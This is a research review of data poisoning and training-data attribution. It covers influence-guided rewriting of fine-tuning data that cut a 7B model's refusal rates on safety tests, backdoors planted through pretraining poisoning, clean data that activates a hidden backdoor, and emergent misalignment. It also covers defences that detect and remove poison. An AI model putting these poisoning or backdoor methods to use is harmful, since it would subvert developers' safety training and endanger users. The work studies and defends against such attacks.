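Engstrom and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a small amount of poison can do serious damage to a deep network. They class influence functions among the approximations to metagradients, so the result also suggests that better estimates would make better attacks. But their attacker had more freedom than Koh and Liang's, because it could change labels as well as pixels and did not have to keep the altered images looking normal.

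The method also takes much more computation than an influence function. Each metagradient takes more computation than training the model once, and the attack needs a new one for every round of changes. This is practical for a small image classifier, but attacking a large language model this way would require enormous resources or a small proxy. Engstrom and colleagues did compute metagradients for a language model with 2 billion parameters, but they used them to select useful fine-tuning data, not to poison the model.

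### Rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, a study of how to control a model's behaviour, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for an attacker who targets language models. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples of instructions and responses, then used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples that should most strengthen or weaken a chosen behaviour. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained the models.

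The main experiments tried to change how often a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting or reweighting influential training examples did not reliably work better than doing the same to random ones, and it sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Selecting more examples or using different weights didn't solve the problem. Rewriting the examples' responses worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter model originally declined 47% of unanswerable questions. Replacing the responses in random examples with refusals raised this to 50%, while doing the same to influential examples raised it to between 60% and 63%.

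Luo and colleagues then tested whether rewriting could change how the 7-billion-parameter model handled harmful requests. The table shows the model's scores on five safety tests after different attempts to weaken its refusals, with higher scores being safer. The influential examples are those that should have strengthened refusal the most.

| Safety test | No change | Influential examples deleted | Random examples rewritten | Influential examples rewritten |
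|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.1% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 41.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 93.7% | 94.7% | 67.7% | 51.4% |
| TrustLLM | 76.3% | 73.8% | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 79.2% | 78.4% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Do Anything Now | 69.3% | 66.7% | 52.0% | 56.7% |

Rewriting examples did a lot of damage, even though deleting them had little effect. On the first three tests, rewriting influential examples did much more damage than rewriting random ones. On the other two, rewriting random examples did about as much damage, so an attacker who could change 2.5% of the fine-tuning data would gain little from attribution. Luo and colleagues measured these effects early in fine-tuning, and some might fade with more training.

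Rewriting can also make a model too cautious. When Luo and colleagues rewrote influential examples to encourage refusal, the model's score on a test of harmless requests fell from 52% to 25%. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it only to 50%. An attacker who wanted to make a model less useful could therefore benefit from knowing which examples are influential.

The scores were meant to predict the effect of reweighting examples, but they were more useful for choosing examples to rewrite. One possible reason is that many other examples may teach the same thing as a deleted example, while a new response can teach something that the rest of the data does not. The scores seem to have identified questions for which the response matters, even when they did not predict the effect of the original response.

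Topic does not fully explain this. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the smallest model's internal activations marked them as unanswerable. Rewriting these examples to discourage refusal had a larger effect at first than rewriting the influence-selected examples, but the effect did not last as well. Selecting examples with TRAK or simpler gradient scores mostly gave results closer to random selection. This comparison used only the 1-billion-parameter model.

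An attacker might not need access to the target model to choose the examples. Rankings from the 1-billion-parameter model generally beat random selection on the other three models, two of which came from different developers. This is much stronger evidence for using proxy models than the image results in *Infusion*. But the ranking covered the same 64,000 examples that the other models trained on, so an outsider would need to know much of the developer's fine-tuning data and be able to change the chosen responses. That is plausible if the developer uses a public dataset or buys examples from a supplier, but otherwise unlikely.

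### Do attackers need attribution?

Someone who can add new documents to the training data may find it simpler to write examples of the behaviour they want. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that poisoning as little as 0.001% of a language model's training data in this way could plant a backdoor that survived later safety training. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as models get larger.

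If the number of documents that an attacker must control stays constant while the training set grows, their share of the data falls. For example, 200 documents are 0.02% of a million but only 0.0002% of 100 million. The effects in *Infusion*, by contrast, weakened in the move to more data and a larger model.

The difference may come from how much clean data each attack has to outweigh. A rare trigger phrase might appear nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns no other response to it from clean examples. An attacker who wants a model to write "cat" instead of "bee" has to outweigh all the ordinary stories about bees. The near-constant number is therefore stronger evidence about backdoors than about attempts to change what a model does with everyday text.

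Explicit examples also require less access. *Infusion* edited the 100 most influential stories in its retraining data, and an outsider who controlled a random 1% of that data could expect to control only one of the 100. The outsider could edit the most influential stories within that 1%, but those edits would have less effect. Someone who adds new documents containing explicit examples can put them anywhere the developer is likely to collect data, and needs no proxy model or gradients.

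Attribution has a clearer advantage in stealth. A document that demonstrates a backdoor contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, so a developer who knows what to look for can search for it. A photograph of a ship edited using influence estimates need not show anything about the attacker's target. This advantage is well supported only for images, and even there the most damaging attack did not have to keep its changes hidden. In text, the edited children's stories were visibly garbled. A few unusually influential examples may also stand out to a developer who computes influence scores on the finished model.

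Attribution is therefore likely to be most useful to an attacker who can already change particular records and needs to hide the reason for the changes, such as an employee of a company that supplies fine-tuning data. Explicit backdoor examples are currently the greater threat to a developer who trains on public web pages.

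## Can influence estimates find and remove poisoned data?

Influence estimates can trace one bad prediction by a small model back to enough of the poisoned training data that removing it stops the attacks researchers have tested. Some methods discard almost no clean data, while others discard thousands of clean examples. The evidence is weaker for language models, especially when hundreds of examples teach the same behaviour, or when the behaviour depends on how poisoned and clean data combine.

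### Tracing a bad prediction

Suppose a company's access system gives administrator rights to a stranger. An investigator can rank the training examples by their influence on that decision, remove the highest-ranked group and retrain. If the retrained model still grants those rights, the investigator removes more examples.

Knowing which decision was bad also makes it easier to decide when to stop deleting data. A defender who simply deletes unusual data has to guess how much to remove, and may leave the attack working by deleting too little or damage the model by deleting too much.

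The ranking fails if the poisoned examples have low scores, as the handwritten zeros did in Hammoudeh and Lowd's test with frogs and airplanes. Without the curvature term, an influence score is the product of three numbers: the length of the training example's gradient, the length of the test input's gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Poisoned examples tend to resemble one another, so each helps the model fit the rest, and their gradients become very short, which lowers their scores.

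For example, a poisoned image might have a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9 with the attacked input's gradient, while a confusing but clean photo has a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.1. The attacked input's gradient is the same for both, so their scores are proportional to 0.009 and 0.5, and the clean photo looks more than 50 times as influential. Renormalization divides each gradient by its length, which leaves scores of 0.9 for the poisoned image and 0.1 for the clean photo.

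Hammoudeh and Lowd's best method, gradient aggregated similarity, adds up these cosines over copies of the model saved during training:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_t\frac{\eta_t}{b}\cos\big(\nabla L(z,\theta_t),\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)\big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters of one saved copy, $\eta_t$ is the training step size at that point and $b$ is the number of examples in each step. The earlier copies matter because poisoned data has to push the model towards the wrong answer at some stage, even if its gradients have almost vanished by the end.

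A second version renormalizes each layer's gradient separately. In one network, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length for an attacked image. Without this correction, those two layers could obscure evidence from the others.

### Finding the attacker's target

The same scores can show which input an attacker targeted. For each input under suspicion, Hammoudeh and Lowd convert every training example's score $v$ to

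$$\frac{v-\text{median}}{Q},$$

where $Q$ measures the spread of the scores in a way that a few extreme values barely affect. They then check whether, say, the tenth-highest result is unusually large.

If 25,000 scores follow a bell curve, the tenth highest will be about 3.4. If 50 poisoned examples each score 8, the tenth highest will be at least 8. Using the tenth-highest score instead of the highest prevents a single odd but harmless example from raising an alarm, but an attack with fewer than ten examples could go unnoticed.

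Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on four published attacks. The speech attack used a burst of white noise as a trigger to make a model misclassify spoken digits. The image backdoor used altered pixels or faint noise. The other two used no trigger; one targeted a chosen phrase in film reviews and the other a chosen photo. The table shows the results when the defender started from one attacked input and removed the training data with the highest influence scores.

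| Attack | Poisoned examples | Attack success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 300, or 30 per digit | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Film-review poisoning | 50 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Image poisoning | 50 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

After the removal, the attack always failed on the chosen input, but this was guaranteed because the procedure removes data until the prediction changes. Better evidence that the scores work is that the procedure removed little clean data and also weakened the attack on other inputs with the same trigger, which the defender had not examined. The speech attack's success rate on all such inputs fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. Average accuracy on clean data changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

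The method also found the targets of the two backdoor attacks and the film-review attack almost perfectly. In the image-poisoning attack, it ranked the target first about three-quarters of the time. These results are strong, but the film-review model has only 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried a simpler attack than the adaptive one described earlier, hiding the trigger in images that naturally have little influence on the target. This lowered the score for finding the poisoned images by only 7%, to 0.93 out of 1, even though the attacker knew the network's starting parameters. An attacker could also plant data that tricks the defender into deleting useful examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much the procedure can remove before a person has to investigate.

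### Changing the suspicious input

Another way to separate poison from clean data is to alter the suspicious input and see whose influence disappears. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, give the input a random label and blur, rotate or recolour the image. If $I(z,x)$ is the influence of training image $z$ on test image $x$, and $g_j$ is one of these transformations, they calculate

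$$\Delta_j(z)=I\big(z,g_j(x)\big)-I(z,x).$$

Poisoned images have a strong influence because they link the trigger to the attacker's label. Transforming the input breaks that link, so their influence falls under almost every transformation. A clean image's influence may fall under some transformations but usually not under nearly all. The method flags a training image only if its influence drops sharply in almost every case.

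Li and colleagues tested the method against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. BadNet adds a small patch to training images and changes their labels. The frequency trigger hides a faint pattern across the whole image and also changes the label. Witches' Brew makes invisible changes to images and leaves their labels correct.

The Delta-Influence paper compared its method with EK-FAC, TRAK and three detectors that don't estimate influence. Activation clustering looks for two distinct groups within one class, spectral signatures look for images with unusual internal activations, and the third detector looks for the traces that triggers leave in an image's frequencies. A defence counted as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after the flagged images were removed and the model was retrained. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six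 tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. EK-FAC and activation clustering, the next best, succeeded in three each.

| Dataset and attack | Poison found by EK-FAC | EK-FAC's flagged images that were poisoned | Poison found by Delta-Influence | Delta-Influence's flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
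| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Most of the images that either method flagged were clean. To find the 500 images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 of the 50,000 training images. Delta-Influence flagged about 3,800, so a defender would still discard some 3,300 clean images. Discarding them hardly affected accuracy on these datasets, but it could matter more if the discarded examples were rare medical cases.

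Both parts of the transformation helped. Against the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, changing only the label detected 97.5% of the poisoned images, but only 4% of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing only the image detected 68.9%, and 14.4% of the flagged images were poisoned.

Witches' Brew shows that a defender doesn't always need to find most of the poison. On CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely, although they included only 19.4% of the poison. Removing the other 80.6% had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisoned images contributed to the attack. That is probably right, but the flagged group also included roughly 2,800 clean images, and removing some of them may have helped too.

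On Imagenette, where Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, EK-FAC also stopped all three attacks but discarded more clean data. When the defender started with one image containing the BadNet patch, accuracy after retraining was 68.7% with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Delta-Influence. With ten such images, accuracy with EK-FAC rose to 75.8%. Removing only the training images that consistently scored high across the ten raised it to 77.8%, because this spared many clean images.

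Li and colleagues also compared five ways of removing the flagged images' effects from a trained model. Retraining from scratch worked well, and so did catastrophic forgetting, which continues training without the flagged images and takes less computation. SCRUB, which trains the model to do worse on those images, and SSD, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to them, also stopped the attacks but reduced accuracy, because many of the flagged images were clean. BadT didn't reliably remove the poison. Of these methods, only retraining gives a deep network the formal guarantee of certified removal.

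A defender can use one known poisoned training image to search for the rest. This search failed against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, where the attack still worked every time after retraining, but the search succeeded on CIFAR-100. Poisoned images jointly affect the target but may have little influence on one another, so a bad prediction is a better starting point for the search.

### Toxic text in language models

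Language models can learn unwanted behaviour without an attacker, for instance from toxic text on the web. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried the standard method of ranking documents by their influence on toxic sentences, removing the top ones and retraining. Their model had 160 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of text. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by a third but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

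Many harmless documents received high scores because toxic sentences consist mostly of ordinary words. A model can learn from a harmless document where to put "the" or a comma, which also makes a toxic sentence more likely. Giving a long document a single score can also hide one toxic line, or cause the whole document to be flagged because of it.

IF-Guide therefore scores each token separately and subtracts its influence on harmless sentences:

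$$S=(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(\text{token}),$$

where the two $\bar g$ terms are average gradients for toxic and harmless sentences. If "the" has an influence of 5 on both kinds of sentence, its score is 0. A slur with an influence of 3 on toxic sentences and none on harmless ones scores 3.

The method selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the tokens. It then trains the model to make these tokens less likely instead of deleting them, because Coalson and colleagues found that models can still learn from the toxic text that remains.

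In tests of IF-Guide, a model with a billion parameters generated 25 continuations of each prompt. With ordinary training, 59% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. IF-Guide reduced this to 6.5%, while removing the examples that a toxicity classifier flagged reduced it only to 36%. The two methods differ both in how they select text and in what they do with it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from influence scores.

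The classifier that measured toxicity also helped to choose the example sentences for IF-Guide. When Coalson and colleagues used a different classifier, trained to recognize subtler insults and stereotypes, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 56% to 23%, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on one classifier. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, also rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying IF-Guide to models after their original training raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and still greatly reduced toxicity.

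### Harmful fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This effect is a useful test for attribution because the harmful answers may have little in common with the training examples that caused them.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how standard influence functions can pick up the wrong features of a model's answer. The researchers examined an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions ranked training text about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food as the most influential. To avoid this, the researchers measured influence on a direction in the model's internal activations that represents an "evil" character, instead of on the words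 of one answer. The most influential topics then included criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

One study fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful. Removing the examples with the highest scores reduced the harmful behaviour in every test, and the study's method did better than influence functions.

But a much simpler method often did nearly as well. It measures how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction before fine-tuning, without estimating any effect of training. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, which also need a long curvature calculation beforehand. The simpler method sometimes failed when the harmful data didn't resemble the behaviour it caused, such as when a dataset of mathematical mistakes made the model more "evil".

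On a real collection of conversations, the simple method also gave the best result. Training on the whole collection raised a model's score for harmful behaviour from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of conversations that the method rated safest raised it to only 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

### When many examples teach the same thing

An attack is harder to remove if a small part of the poisoned data is enough for it to work. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its test answers were harmful. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, using 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order for each choice of examples to remove.

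| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores clearly contained information, because the last two groups had opposite effects. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples was far from enough to repair the model. A random 5% of the examples, or about 300, could cause as much misalignment as the full set, and removing a fifth left about 4,700, roughly 16 times that number.

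A defender who suspected all the career advice could delete the whole dataset. If the bad advice were mixed with good advice, a content classifier might find it better than attribution would. When Paulo and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts, a safety classifier ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with about 92% for EK-FAC. Attribution is more useful when the harmful data looks normal. An attack such as *Infusion* makes many small edits to ordinary text, so the harmful data could be both spread out and hard to recognize from its content.

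Scoring tokens instead of whole examples may also help. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each token in the harmful responses, then repeated the fine-tuning without training on the highest-scoring tokens. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens made no difference. In the Llama model, the confident wording of the bad advice seemed to matter more than medical vocabulary. The method measures which tokens a model learned, not how each training example influenced a later answer, so it supports finer scoring more than it supports influence functions.

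### How clean data can activate a backdoor

Removing redundant poison at least weakens an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the poison has no effect until a developer adds clean data.

Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and another copy fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when they mixed in 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none from anyone else. Training for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

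The poisoned lists alone don't establish whether the German influence goes with the name or with the task of continuing numbers. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on these lists links German to the task, which ordinary questions don't involve. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, so adding them leads the model to link German to the name instead.

Their simplified equation for the strength of the backdoor is

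$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to linking German to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and with $q=1$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76.

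The effect also appeared in two other tests. In an image classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised a backdoor's success on new kinds of digit from 9.8% to 60.5%. In the other test, the poisoned data showed a model following an instruction to cheat on simple tasks. Adding clean examples raised the trained model's rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but barely changed the rate under a normal instruction.

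A developer could therefore test a supplier's data by training on it separately, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the data to the main dataset. Reading the data may not help either. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues did not test influence scores, but their equation suggests when such scores would mislead an investigator. In a mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean lists, removing one clean list would weaken the backdoor about 98% as much as removing one poisoned list, so even perfect leave-one-out scores would barely differ between the two. With 100,000 clean lists, each poisoned list would matter about 400 times as much as a clean one, and the poisoned lists should stand out. An example's score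 can therefore depend as much on the rest of the dataset as on the example itself.

### No bad output and limited compute

Most of these methods need a known failure to start from. Hammoudeh and Lowd's target search doesn't, but to catch a secret trigger, the defender would have to run the search on each input as it arrives, comparing it with the whole training set.

A change inside the model may give an earlier warning than misalignment tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on partly incorrect data made a feature linked to a toxic persona more active, even in some models that still scored 0% on these tests. This could show that a dataset has a problem, but the defender would still need to find the examples responsible.

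Computation is a problem mainly for large datasets. Coalson and colleagues estimate that scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Using a 160-million-parameter model as a proxy, along with some other shortcuts, reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the choice of proxy made little difference to the final toxicity. At that speed, scoring a trillion tokens would still take 7,500 processor-hours.

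Proxies worked less well for emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that one model's scores could help filter data for another, but each model's own scores worked best. Toxic words may be easier to recognize across models than the bad advice that most affects a particular model.

### Defences without attribution

Sometimes a defender can repair a model without finding the cause. In *Persona Features*, researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on correct health advice after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 training steps, 0.5% of its test answers were misaligned. But Clarke and colleagues point to earlier work in which similar repairs stopped harmful answers to ordinary questions but not to prompts that resembled the harmful training data.

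Training separate models on different parts of the data can prevent some attacks. Suppose a developer divides the data among 100 models and lets them vote, and 60 choose one answer and 40 another. Each record affects only one model, so nine poisoned records can change at most nine votes, however influential they are, and the first answer still wins 51 to 49. The developer doesn't need to know which records are poisoned or what the attacker wants.

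The drawback is that each model learns from only 1% of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that defences with such guarantees can make up to ten times as many errors on clean data, partly because they also limit what a model can learn from rare but genuine examples. Training 100 large language models would also be impractical. An attacker with 250 poisoned documents, about the number that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, could get at least one into most of the 100 parts. The guarantee would then fail, although two or three documents per model might be too few to teach the backdoor.

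Provenance records, which show where each example came from, take much less computation than influence estimates. If an investigator finds one poisoned example, the records can point to others from the same supplier. Influence scores failed to lead from one poisoned example to others for the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. Provenance records are less useful for web pages that anyone can edit, and removing a whole supplier may discard a lot of good data.

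The records could also help attribution find many weak poisons. If a supplier provides 1,000 examples with an influence of 0.01 each, none of them will rank above a clean example with an influence of 0.5, but their total influence is 10. The investigator could then retrain without that supplier's examples to measure their joint effect directly.

Even retraining without each supplier's data in turn could point to the wrong supplier. In the experiment with number lists, the German answers disappear if the developer removes either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 clean ones. If one company had supplied the poisoned lists and another the clean ones, both would look responsible. The investigator would have to notice that only one company's lists mention Michael. In nine versions of the experiment, Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts before training, and the model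 never answered in German. A developer might therefore prevent this kind of backdoor without tracing it by removing such identifying details before combining data from different suppliers. However, an attacker could choose a trigger that is harder to recognize than a name.

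## Can people who gain from influence scores falsify them?

People who gain from influence scores can often raise them, even without seeing the scores or the model's parameters. In small experiments, data providers multiplied their payments by slightly altering their records or by opening extra accounts. Dishonest model trainers moved chosen records to the top of a ranking with little loss of accuracy. A cryptographic proof can show that an owner calculated the scores correctly, but not that the data behind them had not been falsified. None of these studies tested a large modern language model or a working data market.

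### Who gains from a false score

In *ZK-Value*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) imagine hospitals that sell patient data for $1 million through a marketplace. The operator divides the money by Shapley value, but quietly moves 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large one that is a valued client. The rural hospital sees only a smaller payment, and the buyer pays the same total either way. A regulator can't recompute the scores because privacy rules forbid it to see the patient records.

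The hospitals have their own reasons to cheat. Any of them could alter its records before sending them, or register twice and send half of its data under each name. Fraud by a hospital needs different defences from fraud by whoever trains the model, because a hospital controls only its own data and accounts, while the trainer controls the parameters and the calculation of the scores.

### Altering records to earn more

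*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who joins a data market as a provider in its second round. For each test example, the model's owner pays a fixed sum for each of the 100 most influential training examples. In most of the image experiments, the owner has already trained on 10,000 examples and adds 1,000 more, 100 of them from the attacker. The attacker may make only small changes to real examples and can't see the training data, the test data, the model's parameters or any influence scores.

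In the Shadow Attack, the attacker knows how the owner trains and has similar data. The attacker trains substitute models and alters the examples to raise the scores computed with those models. The Outlier Attack needs only answers from the first-round model. It changes each example to make the model less confident in the correct label, but leaves the label alone because wrong labels tend to lower an example's value and are easier to spot.

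| Data, model and attribution method | Share of payments with Shadow Attack | Share of payments with Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression, influence function | 0.98% → 4.77% | 0.98% → 6.31% |
| Handwritten digits, small network, TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% | 1.12% → 6.68% |
| Smaller digit dataset, small network, Data Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% | 1.12% → 2.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% | 0.95% → 1.76% |
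| Shakespeare text, small language model, TRAK | Not tested | 0.35% → 0.92% |

According to the published summary, the Shadow Attack raised the attacker's compensation to between 200% and 456% of its original level, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%. When the attacker's share rises from 0.98% to 6.31%, the payment becomes 6.4 times as large, an increase of about 540%. In a $1 million market, the attacker would receive $63,100 instead of $9,800. The 456% figure seems to be an error, since the shares printed beside it, 0.98% and 4.77%, give about 487%.

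Random noise of the same size did not change the logistic regression payments, so those gains came from how the changes were designed. On CIFAR-10, however, noise alone raised the attacker's share from 0.95% to 1.25%, so more than a third of the Outlier Attack's gain there may not have required any knowledge of the model.

### Why favouring outliers invites fraud

The Outlier Attack exploits the tendency of attribution methods to give outliers high scores. In the four-number example (1, 2, 3 and 10, with a mean of 4), suppose that for each test value a buyer pays the person whose record helped most. According to the influence function, a record $z$ helps with a test value $t$ by

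$$\frac{(t-4)(z-4)}{4}.$$

The person with the 10 wins the payment for every test value above 4, and the person with the 1 wins it for every test value below 4. The other two earn nothing. But if the person with the 2 reports 0.9 instead, the mean falls to 3.725, and that person now wins the payment for every test value below 3.725.

The payment rule makes this worse because the buyer deducts nothing when a record harms predictions, as the 10 does for low test values. A provider therefore gains from any record that greatly improves some predictions, even if it greatly worsens others.

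An altered record also changes the model trained on it, which could in principle undo the gain. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, this effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the dataset. An attack designed on last round's model should therefore still work in the next round if most of the data stays the same. Owners could make cheating harder by replacing most of the data each round.

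Hiding the test data gives only partial protection. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) argues that providers will optimize their data for any valuation rule they can fully observe, and recommends making the value depend on something they can't see, such as a held-out test set. This stops providers from tailoring records to particular test examples. But the attacker in the experiments above never saw the test examples, and a record can be an outlier whichever test examples the owner chooses.

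An owner could refuse to pay for differences in rank that a small change in the data might reverse. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) calculates a range within which each score must stay if the data shifts by a limited amount. Under the usual measure of distance between datasets, the ranges for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 were too wide to guarantee the order of any pair of training examples. Under a measure adapted to the network's features, the ranges guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs.

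A record's self-influence also provably determines how unstable its scores can be, so the scores that earn the most tend to be the least certain. An owner could inspect records with high self-influence before paying for them. In one test, the 20% of records with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the mislabeled ones. But genuine records of rare cases also have high self-influence, so refusing to pay for all such records would penalize providers who supply unusual data.

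### Forging memorization scores

Some researchers propose paying more for examples that a model memorizes, because rare examples can be valuable. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that a seller can deliberately produce examples that a model memorizes. The seller changes only its own images and doesn't need to know the scoring method or anything about other people's data.

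The seller treats each image as a grid of numbers and replaces it with its pseudoinverse, the equivalent for grids of turning $x$ into $1/x$. Inverses magnify small differences. For example, the inverses of 0.10 and 0.05 are 10 and 20. The resulting image resembles nothing else in the training data, so a model can learn its label only by memorizing it. Using a theorem about stability, Do and colleagues argue that any accurate training algorithm will strongly memorize some possible inputs, unless it has a guarantee such as differential privacy.

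One experiment measured memorization on CIFAR-10 by training 100 VGG-11 models. Ordinary images had an average score of 0.23. Forged images scored higher than ordinary ones by 0.43 when the seller submitted 10 of them, by 0.23 with 100, and by 0.09 with 1,000. The advantage per image probably shrinks because a model can learn from one forged image how to classify others. If payment were proportional to the total score, a larger batch would still earn more, since the total gain rises from 4.3 to 23 to 90.

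The forged images look obviously strange. Do and colleagues rightly argue that people can't inspect millions of examples and that images which look useless to a person sometimes help a model, but a buyer could probably find many of the forged images with an automatic filter. In the same study, small changes that moved images towards the model's decision boundary but left them looking normal had almost no effect on three substitutes for the memorization score that take less compute. The attack is therefore better evidence that memorization is a bad basis for payment than that sellers could use the attack undetected.

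### When the model's trainer is dishonest

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies an owner who leaves the data unchanged and calculates the scores honestly, but chooses a model that gives the ranking they want.

Suppose the only test value in the four-number example is 3.5. With the honest fit of 4, the 1 gets the highest score. If the trainer uses a fit of 3.4 instead, the test value lies above the fit, and the 10 gets the highest score. The dishonest fit is also closer to the test value, so checking accuracy on the test data would not expose it.

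Yadav and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a pre-trained network. For each of 50 randomly chosen training images per dataset, they searched for nearby parameters that would make that image the most influential. When they let accuracy fall by at most three percentage points, they succeeded for 64% of the images in CIFAR-10, 74% in Caltech-101 and 88% in a dataset of pet photos. The success rate rose to between 85% and 94% when they allowed losses of about four to six points.

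Simply giving the chosen image more weight in training never moved it to first place, probably because fitting the image better shrank its gradient. The attack worked less well when the owner computed the scores on test images that the trainer had not seen, except when success only required the chosen image to rank fairly near the top.

A trainer can't promote every record. Yadav and colleagues prove that, for any k, there are datasets containing a record that no logistic regression model could place in the top k. The four numbers show how this can happen. Whatever value the trainer uses as the fit, the estimated benefit of a record rises or falls steadily with its value, so the 1 or the 10 always scores highest and the 2 and the 3 never can. But the theorem proves only that such records exist, and the experiments suggest that a trainer can promote most records.

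The trainer may also want to affect a later decision. Some developers use influence scores from one model to choose how much weight to give each training record, so that a second model is fairer. Yadav and colleagues multiplied all the first model's parameters by a constant. This left its predicted classes unchanged but made it more confident, which changed the scores. For example, the probability it gave the correct label might rise from 73% to 99.3% for one record and from 52% to 62% for another. The second record's gradient would go from about twice as large as the first's to more than 50 times as large, ignoring differences in their features. On standard datasets about income, credit and criminal justice, the change to the first model widened the gap between groups in how often the second model gave a favourable prediction. The gap grew by up to 16 percentage points, with similar accuracy.

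An owner who made up the scores would be easier to catch. In the four-number example, the scores for one test value are always a fixed multiple of the scores for any other, so a made-up number would break the pattern. Yadav and colleagues describe a similar test for auditors who can choose the test examples. That test would not catch an owner who manipulated the model and then computed its scores correctly.

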